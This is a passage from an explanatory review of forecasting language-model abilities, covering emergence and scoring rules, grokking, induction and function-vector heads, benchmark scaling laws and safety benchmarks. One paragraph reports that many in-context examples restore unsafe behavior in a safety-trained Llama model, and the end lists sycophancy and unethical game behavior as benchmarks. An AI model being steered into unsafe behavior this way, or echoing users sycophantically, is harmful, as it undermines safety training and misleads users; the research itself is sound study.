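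The scale at which an ability jumps depends on the model as well as the ability. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models scored near chance, while a version of Google's later PaLM model did better with fewer parameters and less compute. They suggest better training data and a different architecture as possible reasons.

A long flat stretch in performance is also poor evidence that an ability will never appear. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models did no better than guessing when shown one example. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause, and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM, which kept the usual one-directional design, later beat chance after 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations.

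Researchers have attributed sudden jumps in ability to how tests are scored, to luck in training, and to gradual changes inside a model that its test scores do not reflect.

### Scoring without partial credit

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that smooth improvement can look sudden under a strict scoring rule. If an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right independently with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

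| Chance of getting each token right, p | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right, p¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 34.9% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90.4% |

Raising per-token accuracy, p, from 0.5 to 0.8 removes an average of three wrong tokens per answer and adds about 11 points to the score, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one and adds about 56 points. The size of the test also matters. On 100 problems, a model with p = 0.5 has a 91 percent chance of scoring zero, so the test would probably show none of its progress up to that point.

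Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent. A model that fails to carry a one may get several digits wrong. But under the approximation that they are independent, the negative logarithm of accuracy is ten times the loss per token, so it falls as a power law in model size if the loss does. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula to benchmark scores but could not explain it. If the scoring account is right, a forecaster can predict the jump by measuring p in small models.

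Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy jumped as model size increased. The jump became steady improvement when the researchers rescored the same answers by token edit distance. This is the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct an answer. When the researchers generated more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

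Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-bench, where two scoring rules accounted for more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model gives the right option the highest probability. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice score had jumped, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer. They also created jumps on purpose. They trained networks to compress and reconstruct small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted the reconstructions whose error was below a chosen threshold, the score rose abruptly.

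This is strong evidence that some emergence plots get their shape from the scoring rule, but weaker evidence about what the models learned. The formula doesn't explain why p rises. A rise in p on the digits of a sum could mean that a model has memorized more sums or that it carries more reliably. Four models are also too few to show that improvement is smooth, since none had between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

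Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the argument in 2022, when they wrote that exact-match scoring might disguise gradual improvement. They found that loss improved on six emergent tasks even while the scores stayed near chance. They considered the scoring rule an incomplete explanation because many emergent tasks are multiple-choice and don't require a model to get a chain of tokens right. A model's answer to one multiple-choice question can flip suddenly when the right option becomes more probable than a wrong one. But a benchmark averages over many questions, so its score jumps only if many answers flip at about the same scale, and the scoring rule does not explain why they would.

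Exact match is still often the right scoring rule. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a total with one wrong digit is useless to an accountant. Schaeffer and colleagues claim that the reported cases of emergent abilities are probably products of the analysis, but they do not deny that models can have such abilities.

### Luck between training runs

Most emergence plots show one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained 200 small transformers at each size that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

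At many sizes, the models fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As the networks got wider or deeper, more runs landed in the first cluster. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score rose more gradually.

Variation between training runs can produce an emergence plot even when the average score rises steadily. Suppose, hypothetically, that successful runs score 90 percent and failed runs score 5 percent, and that the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. The average score then rises in equal steps from 13.5 to 81.5 percent. A developer who trains one model per size would not see this steady rise. Each model scores either 5 or 90 percent, so the plot shows a jump at some size and may show a fall afterward. Zhao and colleagues found that one seed produced an abrupt curve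 and another a nearly straight one in a counting task with 250 runs per size.

Some of the change was abrupt even across hundreds of runs. No two-layer network learned to add the longer numbers, but some three-layer networks did. Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity for the task. The most common score jumped only at a larger size, so someone who trained only one model at each size would probably have overestimated the capacity needed.

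The clusters are a problem for the claim that smoother scoring makes jumps disappear. Zhao and colleagues rescored the addition models by the largest loss on any token in the answer, a measure with no threshold, and the clusters remained. They also appeared in two tests closer to ordinary language modeling:

- *Multiple-choice questions.* Training large models from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so the researchers took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomized the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained them further on news mixed with MMLU questions. With 5 percent MMLU data, most of the smaller models scored near zero. With 10 percent they split into two clusters, and with more than 20 percent all of them scored around chance or better. The larger model needed less MMLU data.
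- *English questions.* To turn "the dog that can swim will bark" into a question, a speaker moves "will" to the front. A model that always moves the first auxiliary verb would move "can" instead. The training examples fitted both rules, and the test told them apart. With a training mix that favored the correct rule, three-layer models scored around 70 percent. Most six-layer models scored 100 percent, but some scored 0 because they had consistently learned the wrong rule.

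The split between clusters on MMLU mainly reflects whether a model learned the answer format. Guessing scores 25 percent, so a model that scores near zero is failing to give valid answers. The evidence is also limited, because the experiment restarted only part of each network and nobody has trained a frontier model hundreds of times to see whether its abilities vary in the same way. Pretraining loss did not split into clusters in these experiments, which helps explain why forecasters can predict it from single runs.

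If the pattern does hold for larger models, "the ability appeared because the model was bigger" is an explanation like "he got lung cancer because he smoked." Size changes the odds that the ability appears. An interventionist can accept this, but it doesn't explain why one six-layer model learned the right rule and another, trained on the same sentences, did not. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite work that links such clusters to different internal mechanisms, so answering that question means looking inside the models.

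### Gradual change inside a network

The most complete study of what happens inside a network during a jump is of grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and then, after a delay, suddenly learns to handle new ones. Grokking happens during the training of a single network, so the findings apply to jumps across model sizes only by analogy.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30 percent of the possible pairs, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but failed on new ones. After around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100 percent.

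By examining the finished network, the researchers found that it adds by rotation:

1. It turns each input into an angle. At a frequency k, the angle for the number a is a × k × 360/113 degrees, and the network stores its sine and cosine. With k = 14, the number 100 becomes about 140 degrees and 50 becomes about 70 degrees, leaving out full turns.
2. It combines these with the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and the matching one for sines. The result represents the angle of a + b, here 210 degrees.
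3. For every possible answer c, it computes the cosine of the difference between this angle and the angle for c. The cosine is largest, at 1, when the two coincide. The number 37 has an angle of 210 degrees, so it wins.

At a single frequency, the best wrong answer has a cosine of 0.998, barely below the right answer's 1. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the cosines. Different wrong answers come close at each frequency, so only the right answer scores high on all of them.

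Nanda and colleagues checked the intermediate steps by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output made the loss much worse, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70 percent. They replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with the simple trigonometric formulas from their explanation, and the loss rose by only 3 percent. When they blocked the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, these results are good evidence that the explanation is explanatorily faithful.

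The researchers knew the algorithm, so they could track its development with two measures. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when only the five frequencies remain in its output. *Excluded loss* is its loss on the training pairs when those five are removed, so it measures how well the network does by memorization alone.

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on new pairs |
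|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Begins to fall | Rises | Still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

Over some 8,000 epochs, the network built its method for adding while its performance on new pairs hardly changed. That performance jumped afterward, while the network was losing its memorized answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a training setting that constantly shrinks the weights and so favors the solution that needs smaller ones. Without weight decay or a similar setting, their networks did not grok.

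The loss on new pairs dropped suddenly even though it is a continuous measure, so smoother scoring would not have removed this jump. Restricted loss, which is also continuous, started falling thousands of epochs earlier because it isolates the part of the network that was improving. Schaeffer and colleagues were right that the choice of measure matters, but here the researchers had to understand the mechanism to find a measure that revealed the progress.

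### Measuring progress before the jump

Nobody could have calculated either measure during that training run, because both require the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read off the finished network. They say they cannot predict when a jump will come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that researchers usually derive progress measures from a completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training.

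There are exceptions. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) traces the idea of progress measures to a 2022 study of sparse parities by Boaz Barak and colleagues. Sparse parities are puzzles whose answer depends on whether a few hidden bits among many contain an odd number of ones. Barak and colleagues first proved that training would amplify a certain mechanism, then devised a measure of it. Such a proof is easier for a puzzle this simple than for most tasks.

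A mechanism can also support other predictions. In 2023 Vikrant Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a more efficient general one. They predicted from this that a network that had grokked would lose the ability if trained further on too little data, and that a network trained on an intermediate amount of data would grok only partially. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that experiments confirmed both effects.

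Some measures require no knowledge of the mechanism. The sum of a network's squared weights, for example, fell smoothly while Nanda and colleagues' circuit was forming. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested a similar measure as a warning signal for grokking in networks that classify handwritten digits. It gave warning in ordinary runs, but not when he changed the training so that the size of the weights no longer tracked progress.

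Howe had more success with a signal based on a known mechanism. He trained 30 two-layer transformers, identical except for their seeds, on an artificial language with repeated passages. Each suddenly learned to continue the repetitions when parts called induction heads formed, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Earlier studies had shown that induction heads depend on a simpler part that uses information from the previous token. In Howe's runs, this simpler part appeared a median of 975 steps before the ability. The best rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

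He then fixed the forecasting rule and applied it to new runs. It predicted the right interval in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. He also designed a language in which looking back at the previous token was useful for a different reason, and prevented the networks from learning to continue repetitions. The rule gave a false alarm in all 10 runs. A rule that also required early signs of the ability in the network's behavior gave no false alarms.

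The 975-step gap also depended on the learning rate, and halving the rate more than doubled the gap. A proportional rule, under which the ability appears at about 1.19 times the step at which the signal appears, held up better and passed a small test at a new learning rate. So researchers can specify a progress measure before a run if they already know the mechanism from other networks. The forecast still depends on a fitted constant, and the networks were tiny.

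### Whether claims about emergence can be wrong

According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), many people took emergent abilities as evidence that nobody can forecast what models will be able to do. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object that such a claim may not be scientific. They distinguish a weak version of the scaling hypothesis, in which loss falls as a power law in compute, from a strong version, in which new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls.

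The weak version is falsifiable, because loss could stop falling as developers add compute. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin find it uninteresting by itself, since few people would care about loss if it had no connection with ability. The strong version matters, but it does not specify which abilities will appear or at what scale. A defender can therefore count any new ability in the next model as a success, or reply that the model was still too small if it gains none.

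Rushing and Gomez-Lavin contrast this with cognitive science, where some researchers also call human abilities emergent. Those researchers start from abilities people are known to have and propose how simpler processes produce them, so their theories can turn out to be wrong. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also doubt that tests designed for people measure the same thing in language models. They recommend that AI researchers use several kinds of scoring and register their predictions in advance.

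The argument works against the general claim that scale will bring surprises, but it is less convincing against claims about particular abilities. For example, the claim that nobody can predict from small models when large ones will solve grade-school math problems is specific enough for a successful forecast to refute. The forecasts in *Hinted Scaling Laws* count against it, even though the large models already existed when the forecasts were made, because they show that small models scoring near zero held usable information about the jump.

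*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) offers a simpler way to measure very low success rates. Its method, PassUntil, runs a model on a problem repeatedly until one or two attempts succeed, then estimates the success rate from the number of attempts. It can measure a rate of one in 10,000, which an ordinary test would almost certainly record as zero. The method doesn't suit multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among four options soon passes.

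A defender of emergence could protect the claim by replying that any ability someone manages to forecast was never emergent. But "emergent" would then mean only that no one has yet found a way to forecast the ability. The word would describe what people can forecast, not the models themselves, which supports Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's complaint.

The philosopher Vladimír Havlík defends a different idea of emergence that does not depend on the shape of a graph. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025), he argues that an ability belongs to a network as a whole and that no one can derive it from the activity of individual neurons. No single neuron in Nanda and colleagues' network can add, which fits the first claim. But they worked out how the neurons perform addition together and confirmed it by experiment, which does not fit the second. The second claim could still hold in practice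 for models with billions of parameters, where no one has produced an account nearly as complete.

Forecasters also have to name an ability before they can use any of these methods. Hinting requires problems with written solutions, PassUntil requires a way to check answers, and Howe's signal requires a known mechanism. Wei and colleagues pointed out that developers probably don't know all the tasks a model can perform when prompted. Forecasters can make jumps on existing tests less surprising, but they have no comparable method for an ability that no one has thought to test.

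## Learning from the prompt

In-context learning is a model's improvement from the text or examples in its prompt. Researchers have a well-measured curve of this improvement and a proposed mechanism for it, so they can check one against the other.

They measure it in two ways. The first is to track how the loss falls along a text, as Scheibner and colleagues did with web pages and poetry. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, reduced this curve to a single number, the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. In their trained models with more than one layer, the difference was about 0.4. Such a model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times (e^0.4) the probability that it gives the correct 50th.

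The second way to measure learning from the prompt is to put worked examples in the prompt and count correct answers. For instance, after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should write "Cairo". Accuracy on such few-shot tasks generally rises with the number of examples. Researchers have often treated the two measurements as interchangeable, which caused much of the later disagreement about the mechanism.

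### A formula for the number of examples

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a curve from the assumption that a model works out its task by Bayes' rule. The model starts with a probability for each task it might be facing. Every example then multiplies a task's probability by how well that task predicts the example, and the model rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With one right task and one wrong task, the probability that the model gives to the correct next example after seeing n of them is

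p(n) = [ρ₁P₁^(Kn+1) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₁P₁^(Kn) + ρ₂P₂^(Kn)]

Each constant has an intended meaning. The priors, ρ₁ and ρ₂, are the probabilities of the right and the wrong task before any examples. P₁ is the probability the model would assign to a correct example if it were certain of the right task, and P₂ is the probability it would assign to the same example if it were certain of the wrong task. K, the efficiency, is how much evidence each example provides.

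Suppose the right task has a prior of only 1 percent, P₁ is 0.8, P₂ is 0.2 and K is 1.

| Examples in the prompt | Probability of the right task | Probability of the correct next example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 14% | 0.28 |
| 3 | 39% | 0.44 |
| 4 | 72% | 0.63 |
| 6 | 98% | 0.79 |

Every example multiplies the odds of the right task by four, yet the right-hand column looks like an emergence plot.

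Arora and colleagues first tested the formula on small models they had trained on artificial text from five sources, mixed in equal parts. When they fitted it to the first 5 percent of each curve and predicted the rest, the average error was 4.9 percent of the mean probability, compared with 6.2 percent for a power law, the next best formula. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, as expected from the equal mix of sources. Further training that contrasts preferred and rejected outputs changed the shape of the curves, and all four formulas in the comparison, including this one, fitted worse as that training continued.

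On seven commercial-style models with up to 405 billion parameters, the four formulas had average errors of 16 to 17 percent, and most of the differences between them were not statistically significant. The curves therefore do not show that language models follow Bayes' rule, and Arora and colleagues say only that their results are compatible with it. The Bayesian formula is a phenomenal model, which means that it describes behavior without identifying the mechanism behind it, although its constants are named after internal states.

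Arora and colleagues fitted the formula to a Llama model before and after its developer trained it to follow instructions. The later version had lower priors for unsafe behavior, but with enough examples in the prompt, the inferred probability of the unsafe task still rose to its ceiling. The researchers infer that the training changed the model's priors and left its knowledge of the tasks intact. In the example above, cutting the prior a hundredfold would delay the rise by only about three examples. Researchers can directly test whether enough examples bring a behavior back, but they need other evidence to show what the training left intact, because different constants can produce similar curves, as they did for the Chinchilla formula.

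### Induction heads

The best-known mechanism for in-context learning consists of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* works through the sequence A B C A B, after which the model should predict C:

1. A *previous-token head* in an early layer adds to each position a record of the token just before it. The position of C now holds the information that B preceded it.
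2. At the second B, an *induction head* in a later layer compares the current token with these records. It finds a match at C.
3. The induction head copies C forward, which makes C more probable as the next token.

Induction heads work for any tokens, so Olsson and colleagues identified them by showing models repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorized phrases don't help. An induction head uses the output of a head in an earlier layer, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to form one.

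Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In the models with more than one layer, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion training tokens. By about 5 billion tokens it had risen to roughly 0.4, and it stayed there. The final difference was about the same in large and small models. Induction heads formed during the same period. The change also caused a small bump in the overall loss curve, which is unusual because most new abilities affect average loss too little to see.

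The mechanism also explains details that don't show up in the average curve. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at finishing the name "Dursley" once it had appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

Olsson and colleagues also ran two experiments that went beyond timing. In the first, they removed attention heads one at a time from small models and found that nearly all the in-context learning in attention-only models came from induction heads. In the second, they changed the architecture so that each head could mix information about the previous token into its matching step, which is normally the job of a separate previous-token head. One-layer models then showed the improvement, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models showed it earlier in training. A curve fitted to ordinary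 transformers could not have predicted either result.

The evidence was weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues ran no removal experiments on their largest models and had only about 15 snapshots of each one's training. They also noted that the models might be learning to combine layers in general at that point, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found induction heads that also helped to translate between languages or matched patterns by category, such as a month followed by an animal. This makes a broader role for induction heads plausible, but they called their evidence for it preliminary and indirect.

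### Heads that represent the task

A model cannot produce the answer "Cairo" by copying if the word is not in the prompt. In 2023 two research groups found attention heads whose output, a list of numbers called a function vector, represents the task itself, such as naming a country's capital. To find these heads, researchers record a head's average output on normal prompts for a task. They then shuffle the answers in a new prompt so that the examples are useless, insert the recorded output, and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.

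Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They disabled heads by replacing each head's output with its average, then tested the models on 19 few-shot tasks. Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than disabling induction heads did, and the gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

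Disabling induction heads still did some harm, but induction heads and function-vector heads resemble each other. In most models, the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment without disabling any head that ranked in the top 2 percent for the other role. Disabling the remaining function-vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy, but disabling the remaining induction heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads in models with more than a billion parameters.

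The results for loss were different. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads affected the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens more than function-vector heads did, though less clearly as models grew. Both studies can therefore be right about what they measured, because "in-context learning" had referred to two phenomena with partly different mechanisms. Induction heads account for much of the fall in loss along a text, and function-vector heads account for most of the accuracy on few-shot tasks.

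Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps in the Pythia models, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. They suggested that induction heads may help models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, and proposed testing this by suppressing induction heads during training.

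Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a similar experiment on models with a billion parameters. They trained one model normally. For the other, they ignored the loss on the 32 percent of training tokens that the model could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier matching pair. The second model was 66 percent less accurate at repeating random sequences. In a shorter run, ignoring the same number of tokens at random made almost no difference, so the effect came from the choice of tokens.

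The second model still learned few-shot tasks, at about the same time in training as the normal model. On 34 tasks that require more than copying, it averaged 22.1 percent accuracy when the researchers kept the correct answer out of the examples, compared with 15.1 percent for the normal model. When the answer could appear in the examples, the normal model was slightly more accurate, at 20.6 percent compared with 19.5 percent, partly because it could copy. The second model also developed function-vector heads.

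This is good evidence that few-shot learning does not depend on the sudden change that Olsson and colleagues observed. It does not rule out a smaller role for induction, because the second model still had some induction heads, though they were fewer and weaker. Şahin and colleagues also measured the loss difference using only tokens that copying could not predict. The jump then disappeared even in the normal model, so the original score had mainly measured copying.

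### Smooth curves and sudden changes inside

Even a good curve can be misleading about how the parts develop. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, trained a two-layer network to label items under three different labeling schemes. The network had to infer the scheme from four examples, none of which showed the item in question. With one attention head per layer, its accuracy rose in three jumps:

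- At 30 to 40 percent, the network ignored the examples and in effect guessed which scheme applied.
- At about 75 percent, it used the labels in the examples but not the items they belonged to.
- At 100 percent, it combined each item with its label.

With several heads per layer, the accuracy curve became smoother, but measurements of the individual heads still showed abrupt changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work from 2024 in which the opposite happened, as many heads gradually became better at induction and their combined effect produced a sharp jump. The shape of a curve is therefore weak evidence about whether the mechanism behind it forms suddenly.

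### Predicting when induction heads form

Olsson and colleagues showed what forms during the sudden change but had no rule for when it would happen. Scaling laws for loss give no dates for the appearance of particular parts. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, combined the two approaches. They scored every attention head on repeated random tokens throughout training, noted when the best score began to climb, and fitted a formula to the results:

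U = T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

U is the number of weight updates before induction heads start to form. B is the batch size, the number of text sequences the model processes per update, and C is the context size, the number of tokens in each sequence. Multiplying U by B and C gives the number of training tokens. The constant T is about 574,000.

| Batch size | Context size | Predicted updates | Predicted training tokens |
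|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 32 | 1,024 | 2,160 | 71 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,820 | 60 million |
| 1,024 (Pythia) | 2,048 (Pythia) | 390 | 820 million |

With larger batches, induction heads form after fewer updates but more tokens. The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in which they formed in the 2022 study therefore probably reflects how those models were trained. Other researchers have reported that the heads formed after as few as 64 million tokens.

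Model size made no detectable difference to when the heads formed in 35 models with 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A developer could thus train a tiny two-layer model to learn when the heads will form in a much larger one, or use the formula before training anything. The forecast came from fitting a curve to a quantity that research on mechanisms had identified, and neither method had produced such a forecast alone.

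The formula predicts well, but its reported correlation overstates its accuracy. Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed numbers of training tokens. Both numbers include the same factor, B × C, which varies enormously between models, so the correlation would be high even if the formula predicted the number of updates only moderately well. Their test on held-out models is a better guide, and there the formula usually explained 80 to 90 percent of the variation. Those models already existed, so the test was not a forecast registered in advance. Aoyama and colleagues also trained all their own models at one learning rate. The formula may need a new constant at other rates, since the learning rate affected the timing in Howe's experiments.

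Aoyama and colleagues deliberately varied the batch and context sizes, so by the interventionist standard the formula explains why one model forms induction heads after fewer updates than another. It does not explain the exponents. The researchers suspect that a model learns more from each update when the update covers more tokens. Longer contexts also contain more repeated pairs of tokens, but varying repetition separately changed how strongly the heads developed, not when they started forming.

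Repetition did determine whether the heads formed. In 60 further models trained on generated text, Aoyama and colleagues varied how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it. If the same token followed only 10 percent of the time, induction heads never formed, however common the recurrences were. When 10 percent of tokens were recurrences, a reliability of 30 percent was enough for the heads to form. If a developer removed most repetition from the training text, the heads might therefore never form, and the timing formula would not apply.

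Deriving the effect of context size from the mechanism leads to a different result. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified two-layer transformer that is given pairs of items and labels and must recall the label of one item. They proved that, under idealized conditions, training can change the network in only 19 ways. In experiments, just three of these mattered, and they are the steps of the induction mechanism: one linked each label to the item before it, one matched the question to the right label, and one copied that label to the output. They also proved that the three always develop in a fixed order and that the total time they take grows with the square of the context length.

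In natural text, by contrast, Aoyama and colleagues found that longer contexts led to earlier formation, counted in updates. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. In the simplified task, a longer context only adds wrong labels to choose from, and the network learns from one answer per sequence. In ordinary training, it also provides more tokens to learn from and more repetitions. The derivation explains one effect of context length, while the fitted formula gives the combined result of several.

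The formula applies only to the copying mechanism, and Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether other changes inside models follow a similar rule. It would be harder to predict when function-vector heads develop, which matter more for few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt found that these heads strengthen gradually until the end of training, so there is no sharp rise to predict.

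## Trends across many benchmarks

Forecasters can often predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others, even when they cannot predict it from compute. Benchmark scores are so closely correlated that a few numbers summarize most of a model's results. Researchers use these numbers to compare models from different companies and to track progress over the years.

### A few numbers for many scores

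In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 pretrained models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that a developer trained in a similar way at different sizes.

They analyzed the scores with principal component analysis. Each model has eight scores, so it can be treated as a point in an eight-dimensional space. The method finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. If all the points lay on one line, a model's position on that line would determine all eight scores. The real scores come fairly close to this, with the first direction accounting for nearly 80 percent of the variation and the first three for about 97 percent. The first is roughly a weighted average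 of all the benchmarks, the second emphasizes math and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming.

Within a family, a model's position along the first direction rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues therefore split the scaling law in two:

S = θ log C + ν

accuracy = σ(βS + c)

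C is training compute, S is the model's positions along the three directions, and σ is the S-shaped curve σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). The constants θ and ν differ between families, but β and c depend only on the benchmark, so researchers can fit the second equation to dozens of models at once instead of the three to five sizes in a typical family.

With the extra models included, scores on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, followed smooth S-shaped curves instead of jumping suddenly. Curves fitted to weaker models also predicted where stronger ones would improve. Ruan and colleagues registered their curves in May 2024, and four months later the curves also fitted newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters.

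These predictions have a good record, but they use the new model's scores on other tests, so they can only be made after the model is trained. A developer deciding whether to train the model would have to use the first equation, but its θ and ν are unknown for a new training recipe.

### One scale for models and benchmarks

Ruan and colleagues needed scores for almost every model on every benchmark. Over longer periods such data don't exist, because developers drop a benchmark once models have nearly solved it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by estimating the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together:

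score = σ(s × (ability − difficulty))

Each model has a single number for its ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope is steep if the questions are all about equally hard. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4. GPT-4, with an estimated ability of 1.60, would score 17 percent. OpenAI's o1, at 2.28, would score 75 percent, and GPT-5, at 2.65, would score 93 percent.

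A program adjusts all the constants until the predicted scores match the known scores as closely as possible. The data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairs. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models link their benchmarks. Only differences between the numbers matter, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, to zero. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same method with a different scale.

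The ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues gave the program no dates or compute figures, so they did not build this steady rise into the method.

On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation explained 81 percent of the variation on average. Some of its errors were systematic. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, where Google's Gemini models beat their predictions. Greg Burnham, who analyzed essentially the same data, found a second component that combines strong coding with weak vision and math, which he named "Claudiness". The ability estimates also depend on which benchmarks are included. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight.

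### Cause or summary

GPT-5's ability score of 2.65 is calculated from test scores. Using it to explain why GPT-5 does well on a new test is like saying that opium causes sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue," which names the tendency without explaining it.

Psychologists have long argued over a similar number for people. In 1904 Charles Spearman found that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and he proposed that a single general intelligence, g, was responsible. Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that the same pattern would appear if each test drew on many small, independent abilities, because any two tests would share some of them. In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that the pattern could also arise if separate abilities helped one another develop, so correlations between scores can't show which account is right.

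Language models' benchmark scores have at least one known common cause, which is training. Training a larger model on more text usually improves its performance in both law and math, and this could happen even if the two skills used entirely different parts of the network. Similarly, children's shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. In the terms used earlier, the common factor may reflect the models' causal history without corresponding to anything in their constitution.

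The size of the factor also depends on which models researchers include. When the models range from very small to very large, almost all scores rise together, much as they do among children of different ages. Among models of similar strength, specialties such as Claude's coding should stand out more.

Researchers can test whether a single internal ability produces all the scores by running experiments that psychologists cannot. If it does, training that improves one score through that ability should improve the rest. The models trained on extra code reached a low loss on code without getting better at conversation, which suggests that at least some gains are more specific. Disabling function-vector heads lowers accuracy on many few-shot tasks, so those heads may be one component that the tasks share. That alone would not show that differences in those heads account for the differences between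 models.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

If most scores rise together, a rising score on a safety benchmark may show only that models have become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested this on 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* (2024). They ranked the models by general capability, using the first principal component of their scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks, and compared this ranking with the models' rankings on safety benchmarks. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models score as safer.

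| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

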